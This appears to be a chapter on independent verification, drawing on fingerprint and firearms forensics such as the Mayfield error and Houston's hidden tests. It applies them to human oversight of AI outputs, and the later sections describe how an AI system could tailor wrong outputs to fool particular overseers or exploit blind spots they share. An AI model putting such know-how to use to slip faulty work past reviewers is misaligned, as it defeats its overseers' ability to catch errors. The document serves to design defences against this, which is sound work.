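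The two men's prints were similar. Green had charted 15 features that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. Ten matched features on Daoud's finger in roughly the same arrangement. The other five were not on Daoud's finger, and the examiners had apparently read them into the blurred print after seeing Mayfield's clean one.

The computer search made a misleading resemblance more likely because it picks out the closest prints in a huge collection. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated such complaints, recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of which had started with a computer search. An AI system that writes many versions of a program and submits the one that looks soundest creates a similar danger, because selecting this way favours convincing mistakes.

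The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but other witnesses gave no sign that he had been hasty. Moses had no reason to please the FBI and still reached the same conclusion, but he knew the FBI's answer. He recalled that after he found eight corresponding features, his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The case therefore can't show whether the examiners influenced one another or whether the resemblance would have fooled all four separately.

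There were other reasons to doubt that verification was working. Wieners had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over the unit in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may rarely have challenged them. Examiners could also choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

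### Decoys and the FBI's new procedure

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review team proposed one blind verification for each laboratory report. The verifier would receive the pair of prints that the first examiner had matched and a decoy pair. In up to 10 per cent of these packages, none of the prints would match, so the verifier could not assume that a package contained a match.

In *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, another chapter of the 2006 review, the Inspector General pointed out that under this plan, a verifier in a case with several identifications could tell which check was blind and be less careful with the rest. The Inspector General recommended putting decoy non-matches into a small percentage of all verifications and keeping the first examiner out of choosing them. One consultant warned that the decoys would have to be hard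 to tell from real matches, and that such prints are rare.

The FBI laboratory tried making decoys but found the work difficult and slow. By 2011 it had settled on blind verification for cases where an examiner reached a conclusion about only one print. These cases carry the greatest risk because no other print from the case can support or contradict the conclusion. The rule covers exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches, so verifiers also see real non-matches and can't infer the first examiner's conclusion.

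A supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team, so that the verifier is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier receives an unmarked photograph instead of an image from the search system, which would suggest that the computer had found a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from these materials. The FBI's definition of blind verification requires that the second examiner not know the first conclusion, but includes nothing about hiding who reached it.

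For other matches, the FBI kept ordinary verification, in which the second examiner sees the first examiner's conclusion and notes. The second examiner must still do their own examination and record it separately. The Inspector General accepted this compromise.

### What a second examiner would have caught

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence on independent second opinions about fingerprints. It reports the first part of the research that included the retest described earlier. In this part, 169 examiners judged pairs of prints from a shared pool of 744 pairs without knowing one another's answers. They wrongly matched prints from different fingers in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1 per cent, and wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of pairs from the same finger.

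No two examiners made the same false match. The later paper by Ulery and colleagues lists the other examiners' 143 verdicts on the six pairs, and none was a match. If another examiner had even a 5 per cent chance of repeating such an error, the probability of seeing no repeats in 143 verdicts would be less than one in a thousand. On one pair, however, most of the other examiners reached no conclusion, so a second opinion would probably have raised a doubt without showing that the match was wrong.

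Examiners more often made the same false exclusions. Of all the same-finger pairs that examiners saw, including those they set aside as unusable, a single examiner wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent. If errors had been independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded the same pair 0.3 per cent of the time (5.3 per cent squared). Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85 per cent, about three times as high. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one pair with a badly distorted print, and none identified the match. Adding another examiner would do little to prevent errors on a pair like that.

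Overall, a different examiner would still have caught an estimated 81 per cent of the false exclusions made by the group that took the retest. Checking every exclusion this way would have reduced the group's error rate from 8.8 to 1.7 per cent. Having the same examiner repeat the comparison seven months later would have reduced it to 2.7 per cent.

These figures show what verification could achieve but don't measure how well it works in a working laboratory. The researchers compared separate answers after the test, so no examiner was verifying another's work. The examiners also knew they were taking part in a study. Six false matches are too few to rule out that examiners occasionally make the same one, as in the Mayfield error, although the examiners in that case knew one another's conclusions.

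### What changes when the second examiner is blind

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, a Dutch field study, compared blind and non-blind checks on real cases. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, second examiners disagreed with the first about the strength of the evidence in 42.3 per cent of blind checks and 12.5 per cent of non-blind ones. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times as high in blind checks (0.73 compared with 0.14).

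If the two sets of cases were otherwise comparable, knowing the first conclusion removed about 70 per cent of the disagreements (1 − 12.5/42.3). Scurich and Albright (2026) explain in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the difference between the two disagreement rates was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, for example because only the first could testify in court. Conclusions proposed by higher-status examiners also had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final conclusion.

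Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study shows that examiners influenced one another but not that blind checking made them more accurate. A second examiner who answered at random would also have disagreed often. The non-blind examiners may sometimes have been right to go along with a colleague. The disagreements were also about how strong the evidence was, so many may have been differences of degree.

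The effect of rank is a good reason to hide the first overseer's identity as well as the verdict. An overseer who knows that a respected engineer has reviewed a program may approve it too readily, even if she doesn't know what the engineer decided.

### The argument against non-blind verification

Scurich and Albright argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification. They think it does more harm than no verification, because it tends to reinforce the first examiner's mistakes while giving the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They describe an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test, and a colleague who knew his conclusion and agreed with it without further discussion.

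They also mention a 2024 error at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, which Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure* also covers. Three examiners there made the same basic mistake, matching cartridge cases to a type of gun that could not have fired them. Neither account establishes how much the earlier examiners influenced the later ones.

Whether non-blind verification is worse than nothing depends on how people use it. A court that treats a non-blind check as a second independent opinion will be too confident in the result, but if everyone understands that the check is weak, catching even a few errors is better than catching none. In the Dutch study, non-blind examiners still disagreed with their colleagues in one case out of eight, so they weren't approving everything they received.

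A reviewer who sees the first examiner's notes can also catch errors that a blind reviewer can't, such as a step in the reasoning that doesn't follow or a label on the wrong photograph. She usually needs less time, too. But if she read the notes after recording her own verdict, she could still catch most of these errors and would lose only the time saving. Scurich and Albright themselves say that blind verification needs more research, since the Dutch study is the only one on verifying firearms comparisons.

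### What independence means

Two overseers are independent if, when an output is wrong, one overseer's approval doesn't make the other's approval any more likely. If each approves 10 per cent of wrong outputs, both will then approve 1 per cent. In practice this requires three things:

- *No shared information that could mislead both.* The second overseer must not see the first verdict, and ideally the two should not rely on the same persuasive summary.
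- *No shared selection.* Neither the first overseer nor the AI system may choose who gives the second opinion.
- *No shared weakness.* The overseers must not tend to miss the same faults.

The Mayfield verification failed on the first count and probably on the last. Hiding Green's conclusion would have removed a source of influence, but the two men's fingerprints would still have looked alike.

The cost of failing to meet these conditions can be written as a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that each overseer approves a wrong output, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, the correlation is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds $p^2$, divided by $p(1-p)$. Rearranging gives

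probability that both miss = $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$

When each overseer misses 10 per cent of wrong outputs ($p$ = 10 per cent), a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1 to 5.5 per cent. The fingerprint figures can be converted into correlations in the same way. The table gives the joint miss rate for each correlation at the same value of $p$.

| Correlation | Both miss | Comparable situation |
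|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Complete independence |
| 0.11 | 2.0% | False exclusions by two fingerprint examiners |
| 0.23 | 3.1% | False exclusions by one examiner, seven months apart |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | Hypothetical |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | The second overseer gives way in 70% of disagreements |
| 1 | 10.0% | The second overseer repeats every miss |

The 70 per cent row uses the figure from the Dutch study and assumes that it applies to wrong outputs, which nobody has tested. If the second overseer would have rejected a wrong output but defers to the first with probability $c$, the chance that both approve it is $p[p + c(1-p)]$. This is the same formula with $c$ in place of $\rho$, so deferring to a colleague with probability $c$ is as harmful as sharing her blind spots to the same degree.

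Two overseers' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate, because some outputs are more deceptive than others, and better blinding would not change this. Suppose that one in five wrong outputs fools half of all overseers and the other four fool nobody. Each overseer then misses 10 per cent of wrong outputs, and two overseers both miss the same 5 per cent, a correlation of 0.44.

A less skilled second overseer can be more useful than an expert who thinks like the first. If the first overseer misses 10 per cent of wrong outputs and a colleague from another field independently misses 30 per cent, 3 per cent of wrong outputs get past both. If the second overseer is instead an expert who also misses 10 per cent, and the two experts' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both.

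### Two overseers of an AI system

Code review software often shows earlier approvals and comments. An organisation that wants independent opinions has to hide them until the second overseer has recorded her own verdict. If it sends her only work that a colleague has approved, she will know the first verdict anyway. The FBI's solution of including some rejected work, without marking it as rejected, applies fairly well here.

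Revisions can also make the second check less independent. If the first overseer asks for changes and the system makes them, the second overseer may get a program whose explanation answers her colleague's objections. That explanation can draw her attention to the places he checked. She should see the final program without the exchange between him and the system, at least at first.

A second overseer protects best against tailoring when the system doesn't know who she will be. Suppose tailoring raises the first overseer's approval of wrong outputs from 10 to 40 per cent, while an independent colleague still approves 10 per cent. Both overseers would then approve only 4 per cent of wrong outputs in common. The second opinion reduces the benefit of tailoring, even though it can't stop the system from fooling the first overseer.

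If the system knows both overseers and can choose which faults to include, the formula understates the risk. If there are 100 equally common kinds of fault and each overseer overlooks ten, chosen at random, an average of 1 per cent of ordinary faults will get past both. But the chance that their two lists share at least one kind of fault is about 67 per cent, and a system that knew both lists could use that kind every time. With three overseers, the chance that all three lists share a kind of fault is about 10 per cent. This is a reason to draw a second overseer at random after the system has finished its work, and to add a third for the most dangerous decisions.

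Where only one person is qualified, she could judge the work again later without being told she had seen it before. This helps against momentary lapses, and in the fingerprint retest it caught about 70 per cent of false exclusions. It protects much less against tailoring, because a system that had learned her lasting weaknesses would produce outputs that trigger the errors she repeats. She may also remember a long program better than an examiner remembers a fingerprint.

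### When AI assistants make the same mistakes

Many overseers use AI systems to help check the work of other AI systems. Two people who consult the same assistant may record their verdicts separately and still make the same mistake, because both trusted its summary. Giving them different assistants helps only if those assistants make different errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become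 more similar as their capabilities increase. It also found that models acting as judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

The 60 per cent figure can't be used as the correlation in the formula, because it shows how often both models made the same error on questions they both got wrong, not how often they were both wrong. Both studies also tested models that are now well behind the best ones, mostly on questions with fixed answers. Even so, they are evidence against assuming that a second company's model provides an independent opinion. An organisation could measure how independent several assistants are directly, by giving them the same faulty programs and counting how often they miss the same fault.

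A person and an AI system may complement each other better than two AI systems do, provided the person judges the work before reading the AI's view. The AI's wrong answers may still sway her afterwards, as they swayed many people in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, so the organisation should keep both her first and her final verdict.

### The European two-person rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a second human check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are among the uses where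 a false match could do the most harm.

Under the Act, this obligation was originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest.

The word "separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's verdict, but this isn't explicit in the article. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatically logging each verification could be enough. Two colleagues looking together at the same highlighted candidate might therefore meet the requirement. This would resemble the process that failed in the Mayfield case, in which a computer proposed a match and people who knew one another's conclusions confirmed it.

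A stricter version would show each person several candidates in random order, hide the software's score and the other person's choice, and have someone else pick the second verifier. The Act doesn't prevent an organisation from doing this.

### Paying for second opinions and settling disputes

The main practical objection to independent verification is the staff time it takes. The Inspector General warned that even the fuller notes recommended after the Mayfield case would require many more examiners or fewer cases. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes a six-month trial in which examiners at the US Army's crime laboratory blindly verified every fingerprint comparison, to measure how long this took and how often they disagreed. Verifiers did not see the first examiner's notes or conclusion, and were not told whether a known print belonged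 to a victim or came from a computer search. They could still ask for relevant facts, such as the surface on which the print was found.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system submits 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. Each overseer approves 10 per cent of faulty programs and 95 per cent of sound ones. The first overseer approves 10 faulty programs and 855 sound ones, and a second overseer reviews all 865. If their errors are independent, she catches nine of the ten faulty programs, or one for every 96 reviews. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she catches only half as many, four or five, or one for every 192 reviews.

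The company could reduce the cost by asking for second opinions only on programs that could do serious damage, but it should not let the AI system decide which programs qualify. It also cannot rely only on the first overseer's doubts, because tailoring is most successful when she has none. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners rated 13 of their 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious. The FBI's rule avoids this problem because it depends on the type of case, not on how confident the examiner feels.

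The second overseer in the example would also reject about 43 of the 855 sound programs, so only nine of the 52 disputes would concern faulty programs. Rejecting every disputed program would be safe but wasteful, while approving one whenever the first overseer insisted would make the second opinion pointless.

When two examiners disagree, forensic laboratories usually start with a discussion. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that 8 of 40 blind firearms verifications at the Houston Forensic Science Center led to a consultation, in which the two examiners discuss their reasons until they agree. If they can't, a third examiner does an independent analysis, but none of the eight cases needed one. The figures don't show whether the examiners agreed each time because of the better argument or because one of them gave way.

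After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General worried that if a laboratory treats disagreement as a conflict to resolve, one examiner may be "talked into" agreeing with the other, and the second opinion loses its value. The Inspector General suggested starting again with new examiners. The FBI instead kept a system in which the two examiners exchange notes and discuss their differences, and unresolved disputes go up through management. But it added two safeguards. Examiners must record every dispute in the case file, and another examiner must blindly verify any match that results from a dispute.

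For AI oversight, a fresh overseer seems better than a senior one, given the effect of rank in the Dutch study. In the example, a third independent overseer with the same error rates would approve about 41 of the 43 disputed sound programs and about one of the nine faulty ones. This would take only 52 extra reviews. She would probably do somewhat worse in practice, since disputed programs are likely to be harder to judge.

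The third overseer should first judge the program without knowing who took which side. She can then read both colleagues' reasons, because one of them may have found a fault she missed. A majority should not simply overrule a colleague who has found a fault, because if he can produce an input that makes the program fail, the program is faulty no matter how many people approved it.

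## Testing overseers with cases whose answer is known

An organisation that blinds its overseers, assigns them at random and asks for second opinions still needs to find out how often they approve faulty work. Its ordinary records contain their verdicts but not the right answers. It can measure their error rate with known-answer tests, which are cases with known correct answers placed among real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center has hidden such tests in its casework since 2015, and an AI company could adapt the method to detect tailoring.

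### Why ordinary records are not enough

Comparing two overseers' verdicts reveals some errors, because when they disagree about whether a program is sound, one of them is wrong. But it can't reveal the errors they share. Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 programs and approve every sound one. Each approves 910 programs, they disagree about 20, and they both reject 80. Two very different situations would produce exactly these records:

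| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 100 | 150 |
| Missed by each overseer | 10 | 60 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 50 |
| Each overseer's miss rate | 10% | 40% |

Forensic laboratories have the same problem, since nobody can look up which gun fired a bullet from a crime scene. Accredited laboratories therefore have to give their examiners proficiency tests with known answers. Most of these tests are open, meaning the examiners know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received both open tests and test samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

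### How Houston hides its tests

The Houston laboratory is independent of the police but does most of its work for them. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections it tests, started submitting mock cases to the toxicology section in September 2015 and to the firearms section that December. Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. A mock firearms case goes through these steps:

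1. The quality division invents an offence, with a name from an online generator, a Houston address and a genuine police case number.
2. The firearms section's managers fire guns that the police were going to destroy, that belong to staff, or that come from the laboratory's own collection. If they use several guns, they can mark each bullet with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, to keep track of which gun fired it.
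3. Staff package the items like police evidence and take them to the police property room, where they receive ordinary barcodes.
4. The request for analysis goes in under the name of a police officer who has agreed to help.
5. An examiner and a verifier work on the case as usual, and a manager then compares their conclusions with the right answers.

The laboratory also has to keep the fake evidence from affecting real investigations. Police normally enter cartridge cases into a national database that links guns to crimes. Staff package the mock items as if they had been entered, but keep them out of the database.

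According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an examiner who correctly identified a mock case received a gift card, while one who mistook a real case for a mock one had to pay the laboratory's director a dollar. The reward gives examiners a reason to look for tests, which could distract them from the evidence. But it also encourages them to report the tests they recognise, and without those reports the laboratory couldn't tell which results came from examiners who didn't know they were being tested.

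Most of the mock samples passed as real casework. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts across the laboratory completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests, or about 6 per cent. One firearms examiner recognised a test by the smell of the gun.

### No wrong answers but many inconclusive ones

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made 570 determinations. The researchers excluded 12 because nobody could establish the right answer afterwards, and the table shows the other 558.

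| Right answer | Total | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |
| Unsuitable or insufficient for comparison | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory rated no result unsatisfactory, because it accepts an inconclusive answer when the marks don't support a firm conclusion. Neuman and colleagues report that 40.3 per cent of all 558 determinations were inconclusive. Of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, examiners called 42.5 per cent inconclusive. Bullets caused most of the difficulty, partly because only the barrel marks a bullet, while several parts of a gun mark a cartridge case.

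The absence of wrong answers is encouraging but limited evidence of accuracy, because examiners gave a definite answer on only 37 pairs from different guns. Even if they wrongly declared a match in nearly 8 per cent of such answers, they would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 37. The real uncertainty is greater because the same bullet could appear in several comparisons.

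Two examiners also agreed on each conclusion, and the second could usually see what the first had decided. The results therefore measure the laboratory's whole procedure rather than one person's accuracy. They provide little evidence about individual weaknesses, since six of the 11 examiners led three or fewer mock cases in five and a half years.

Inconclusive answers make any error rate hard to interpret. A report by the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) gives the example of an examiner who calls every comparison inconclusive. Her false positive and false negative rates would both be zero, the same as those of an examiner who gets every comparison right. An overseer could achieve the same record by referring every difficult program to a colleague. A test of overseers should therefore report how often they approve, reject and refer sound work, and the same for faulty work.

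### Examiners who recognised a test

In 2025 Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the Houston laboratory's director, Peter Stout, published a new analysis of some of the Houston data. Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners had recognised mock samples. When they did, they were 43.5 per cent more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. An examiner who suspects a test can avoid the risk of a recorded error by calling the comparison inconclusive, so open tests might make examiners look more accurate than they are.

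Critics dispute how much the analysis can show. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has studied firearms examiners, said that several problems prevent firm conclusions. The forensic scientist Todd Weller objected that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. He also described setting one laboratory's tests beside national studies with specific protocols as "comparing apples to oranges." The editor of the journal that published the paper told Undark that the journal had started an investigation because of concerns. No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

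Whatever the journal decides, the analysis is limited because nobody randomly chose which examiners would learn that a case was a test. The three who noticed may have been more cautious than their colleagues, or the samples that looked fake may also have been harder to compare. Stout thinks the difference is probably real but warns that so few examiners may not represent the roughly 900 in the country.

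Scurich and his co-authors also noted that examiners in a survey put the rate of inconclusive results in casework at about 20 per cent, while the rate in formal studies has exceeded 50 per cent. The Houston figures suggest that the difficulty of the tests could also explain at least part of that gap. Examiners there called more than 40 per cent of comparisons inconclusive even when most of the tests were successfully hidden, probably because the laboratory deliberately included difficult comparisons.

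### The proficiency test that many examiners failed

An open test in 2023 had a very different result. Its maker, Collaborative Testing Services, sent examiners bullets from a known gun and four other bullets, and asked which of the four came from that gun. None did. Three came from a second gun, and the fourth was easy to exclude because it came from a different type of gun.

Makers of such tests usually report error rates of 1 per cent or less. But Scurich and Albright calculate that examiners in this test wrongly declared a match in 19.2 per cent of the comparisons with the three harder bullets. About 22 per cent of the examiners made at least one false match. Examiners who made one therefore usually made two or three, which is unsurprising because the same gun had fired all three bullets.

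The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners investigated the mistakes and concluded that they were errors of judgement, not the result of swapped samples. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One believed that his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so he chose the nearest definite answer. But the test kits also varied. A member of the investigating committee bought two kits for one laboratory and found that only one had bullets with enough marks for a definite answer.

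The next table compares the two programmes on pairs from different guns, leaving out the easy fourth bullet. Its last row counts every inconclusive answer first as an exclusion and then as a match, a method some researchers have borrowed from the evaluation of medical tests.

| | Houston, hidden tests | 2023 open test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 143 | 840 |
| Wrongly matched | 0% | 19% |
| Correctly excluded | 26% | 32% |
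| Inconclusive | 74% | 48% |
| Possible range of false positives | 0–74% | 19–68% |

The upper ends of these ranges show how much the result depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. They are not realistic estimates, because nobody is accused when an answer is inconclusive. In the 2023 test, "inconclusive" was scored as correct because it was the most common answer. Excluding inconclusive answers instead raises the error rate to 37 per cent of definite answers.

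### Why neither figure is the error rate of casework

An error rate applies to a particular mixture of easy and hard comparisons. If $w_d$ is the share of real cases at difficulty $d$, and $e_d$ is how often examiners err at that difficulty, then

casework error rate = $\sum_d w_d\, e_d$

Suppose examiners wrongly match 0.1 per cent of easy non-matching pairs and 20 per cent of hard ones. Their overall false-match rate is 0.5 per cent if 2 per cent of the non-matching pairs in casework are hard, and about 10 per cent if half are. Neither the Houston programme nor the 2023 test used a representative sample of casework, so neither shows what proportion of those pairs are hard.

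The conditions of a test can also change the error rates at each level of difficulty. The examiners in 2023 knew they were taking a test, and some guessed at its design. Houston's examiners mostly didn't know they were being tested, but their results come from one laboratory with its own rules and a second examiner on every comparison.

*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), by the statistician Maria Cuellar and colleagues, criticises the larger accuracy studies as well. According to Undark, they examined 28 studies and found flaws serious enough to invalidate them, including counting inconclusive answers as correct. Cuellar's point is that "We don't know how bad this is," not that examiners are usually wrong.

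*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* defends open studies, pointing out that legal protections for research participants require examiners to know they are in a study, and that no evidence shows volunteers to be more accurate than other examiners. Houston's arrangement avoids part of the legal difficulty because its staff know that tests occur but not which cases are tests. An AI company could likewise tell its overseers that some cases are tests without identifying them.

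### Planting flawed outputs

A tester could plant a flawed output by adding a fault to a program that an AI system wrote and recording an input that makes the program fail. That failure shows that an overseer should reject the program. The tester then puts the program into the review queue with the usual task description and test results. If an overseer approves it, the company's software must prevent anyone from using it, much as Houston keeps its mock evidence out of police databases.

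The company also needs cases where the answer is known to be sound, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. These cases are harder to obtain, since a program that passes every test may still contain a fault nobody has found. Mathematics is better suited to this because a computer can check a formal proof. An overseer could then read written explanations of the proof, some containing a false step, and judge whether each one follows it.

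Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Recchia and colleagues used questions with known answers, but their participants had signed up for an experiment and weren't doing their ordinary jobs. Caffier and colleagues used misdirected donation appeals, which provided the comparison needed to test for tailoring but not a measure of errors.

Planted faults measure how often an overseer misses the kinds of errors that testers chose. They can reveal a stable weakness, such as a failure to check how programs handle dates, and so test the first premise of the argument about tailoring. But they can't show whether an AI system has also found that weakness.

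### A crossed test for tailoring

A crossed test needs two overseers, here called Anna and Ben, and wrong outputs that a system wrote for each of them. Each overseer judges some of the outputs written for herself or himself and some of those written for the other. Suppose they approve these shares:

| Judge | Wrong outputs written for Anna | Wrong outputs written for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 18% |
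| Ben | 17% | 29% |

Anna approves 12 percentage points more of the wrong outputs written for her than of those written for Ben, and Ben approves 12 points more of his own than of Anna's. If $a_{jk}$ is the share of wrong outputs written for overseer $k$ that overseer $j$ approves, the tailoring effect is

$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{AA} - a_{AB}) + (a_{BB} - a_{BA})\right]$

which here is ½(12 + 12), or 12 points.

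Having both overseers judge both sets of outputs rules out two other explanations. If Anna were simply lenient, she would approve more of both sets, and subtracting one share from the other would cancel out her leniency. The outputs written for Anna might also be more convincing to everyone. Suppose both overseers approved 30 per cent of the outputs written for Anna and 18 per cent of those written for Ben. Anna's results alone would suggest a tailoring effect of 12 points, but Ben's difference would be −12, so the average would be zero.

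Oversight can fail even when the tailoring effect is zero. For example, both overseers might approve 60 per cent of all the wrong outputs, either because the system exploits a bias they share or because the faults are hard to see. Because the test can't detect a weakness that Anna and Ben share, the company should choose overseers with different training or repeat the test with other pairs.

Outputs written for Ben may also put Anna off, as the misdirected donation appeals sometimes did with their readers. Adding outputs written for nobody in particular would separate the two effects. If Anna approves 20 per cent of the wrong ones, tailoring to her accounts for 10 points of the difference and the poor fit of Ben's outputs for the other two.

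The company can obtain the tailored outputs in two ways. It can instruct the system to fool each overseer, which tests whether the system can tailor its outputs and whether the tailoring works. Or it can give the system ordinary tasks, with the information about Anna or Ben that it would normally have, and use only the outputs that an independent check finds wrong. The second method also tests whether the system tailors its work without being told to. Neither overseer should know whom an output was written for or judge two versions of the same task.

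The ordinary version can also measure whether blinding works. If hiding the overseers' identities from the system reduced the effect from 12 points to about zero, the company would have direct evidence that blinding had stopped the system from tailoring its outputs differently for those two people.

### Realistic tests and enough of them

Planted cases are useful only if overseers mistake them for real ones. Stout told Undark that his staff struggle to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall, because bullets fired into a testing tank come out too clean. Similarly, a programmer who inserts a fault may change the code's style in a way that an experienced reviewer notices. An overseer's AI assistant might also detect the change and warn her.

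Real mistakes that the system made in the past would look more natural, but the company can use only those that somebody eventually found, so the most deceptive ones would be missing. The number of planted faults also matters, because if 5 per cent of an overseer's work contains planted faults and only 1 per cent contains real ones, she may search harder than she would without the tests.

Showing that an overseer rarely misses faults takes many trials. If she catches all of $n$ planted faults, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on her miss rate is roughly $3/n$. To show that she misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults, she would therefore have to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss. If she reviews 20 programs a day and one contains a planted fault, that takes 300 working days. Testing her separately on ten kinds of fault would take 3,000 planted faults, and her habits might change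 before the test ended.

The crossed test needs fewer judgements when tailoring has a large effect. With 100 independent judgements in each of the four groups, the 12-point result in the example would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. If the true effect were only three points, the company would need about 1,500 judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. It could collect that many by combining many pairs of overseers, but the result would be an average, which could hide one very vulnerable person.

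Companies can test overseers more efficiently by starting with suspected weaknesses. If a second overseer often finds date errors that Anna missed, testers can plant more date errors in the outputs she reviews. They should report those results separately, because a test that concentrates on her weak points will make her overall error rate look higher than it is.

### Keeping the results from the system

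A record of which planted faults individual overseers missed would help a tailoring system even more than their ordinary verdicts, because it shows which approvals were mistakes. The company should therefore keep it behind the same kind of firewall as the records from staged release, and give most managers only figures for the whole team. If an AI system helps to create the faults, it shouldn't learn which ones succeeded. For a crossed test in which the system is told to fool Anna, testers should use a separate copy and delete the copy and its notes afterwards. The planted cases also have to stay out of training data, since rewarding the system for a faulty program that Anna approved would teach it what she misses.

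Anna should see her own results. With a planted case, someone can show her what she overlooked soon after she reviews it. If this leads her to start checking dates, the record of her old weakness will also be less useful to any system that obtains it.
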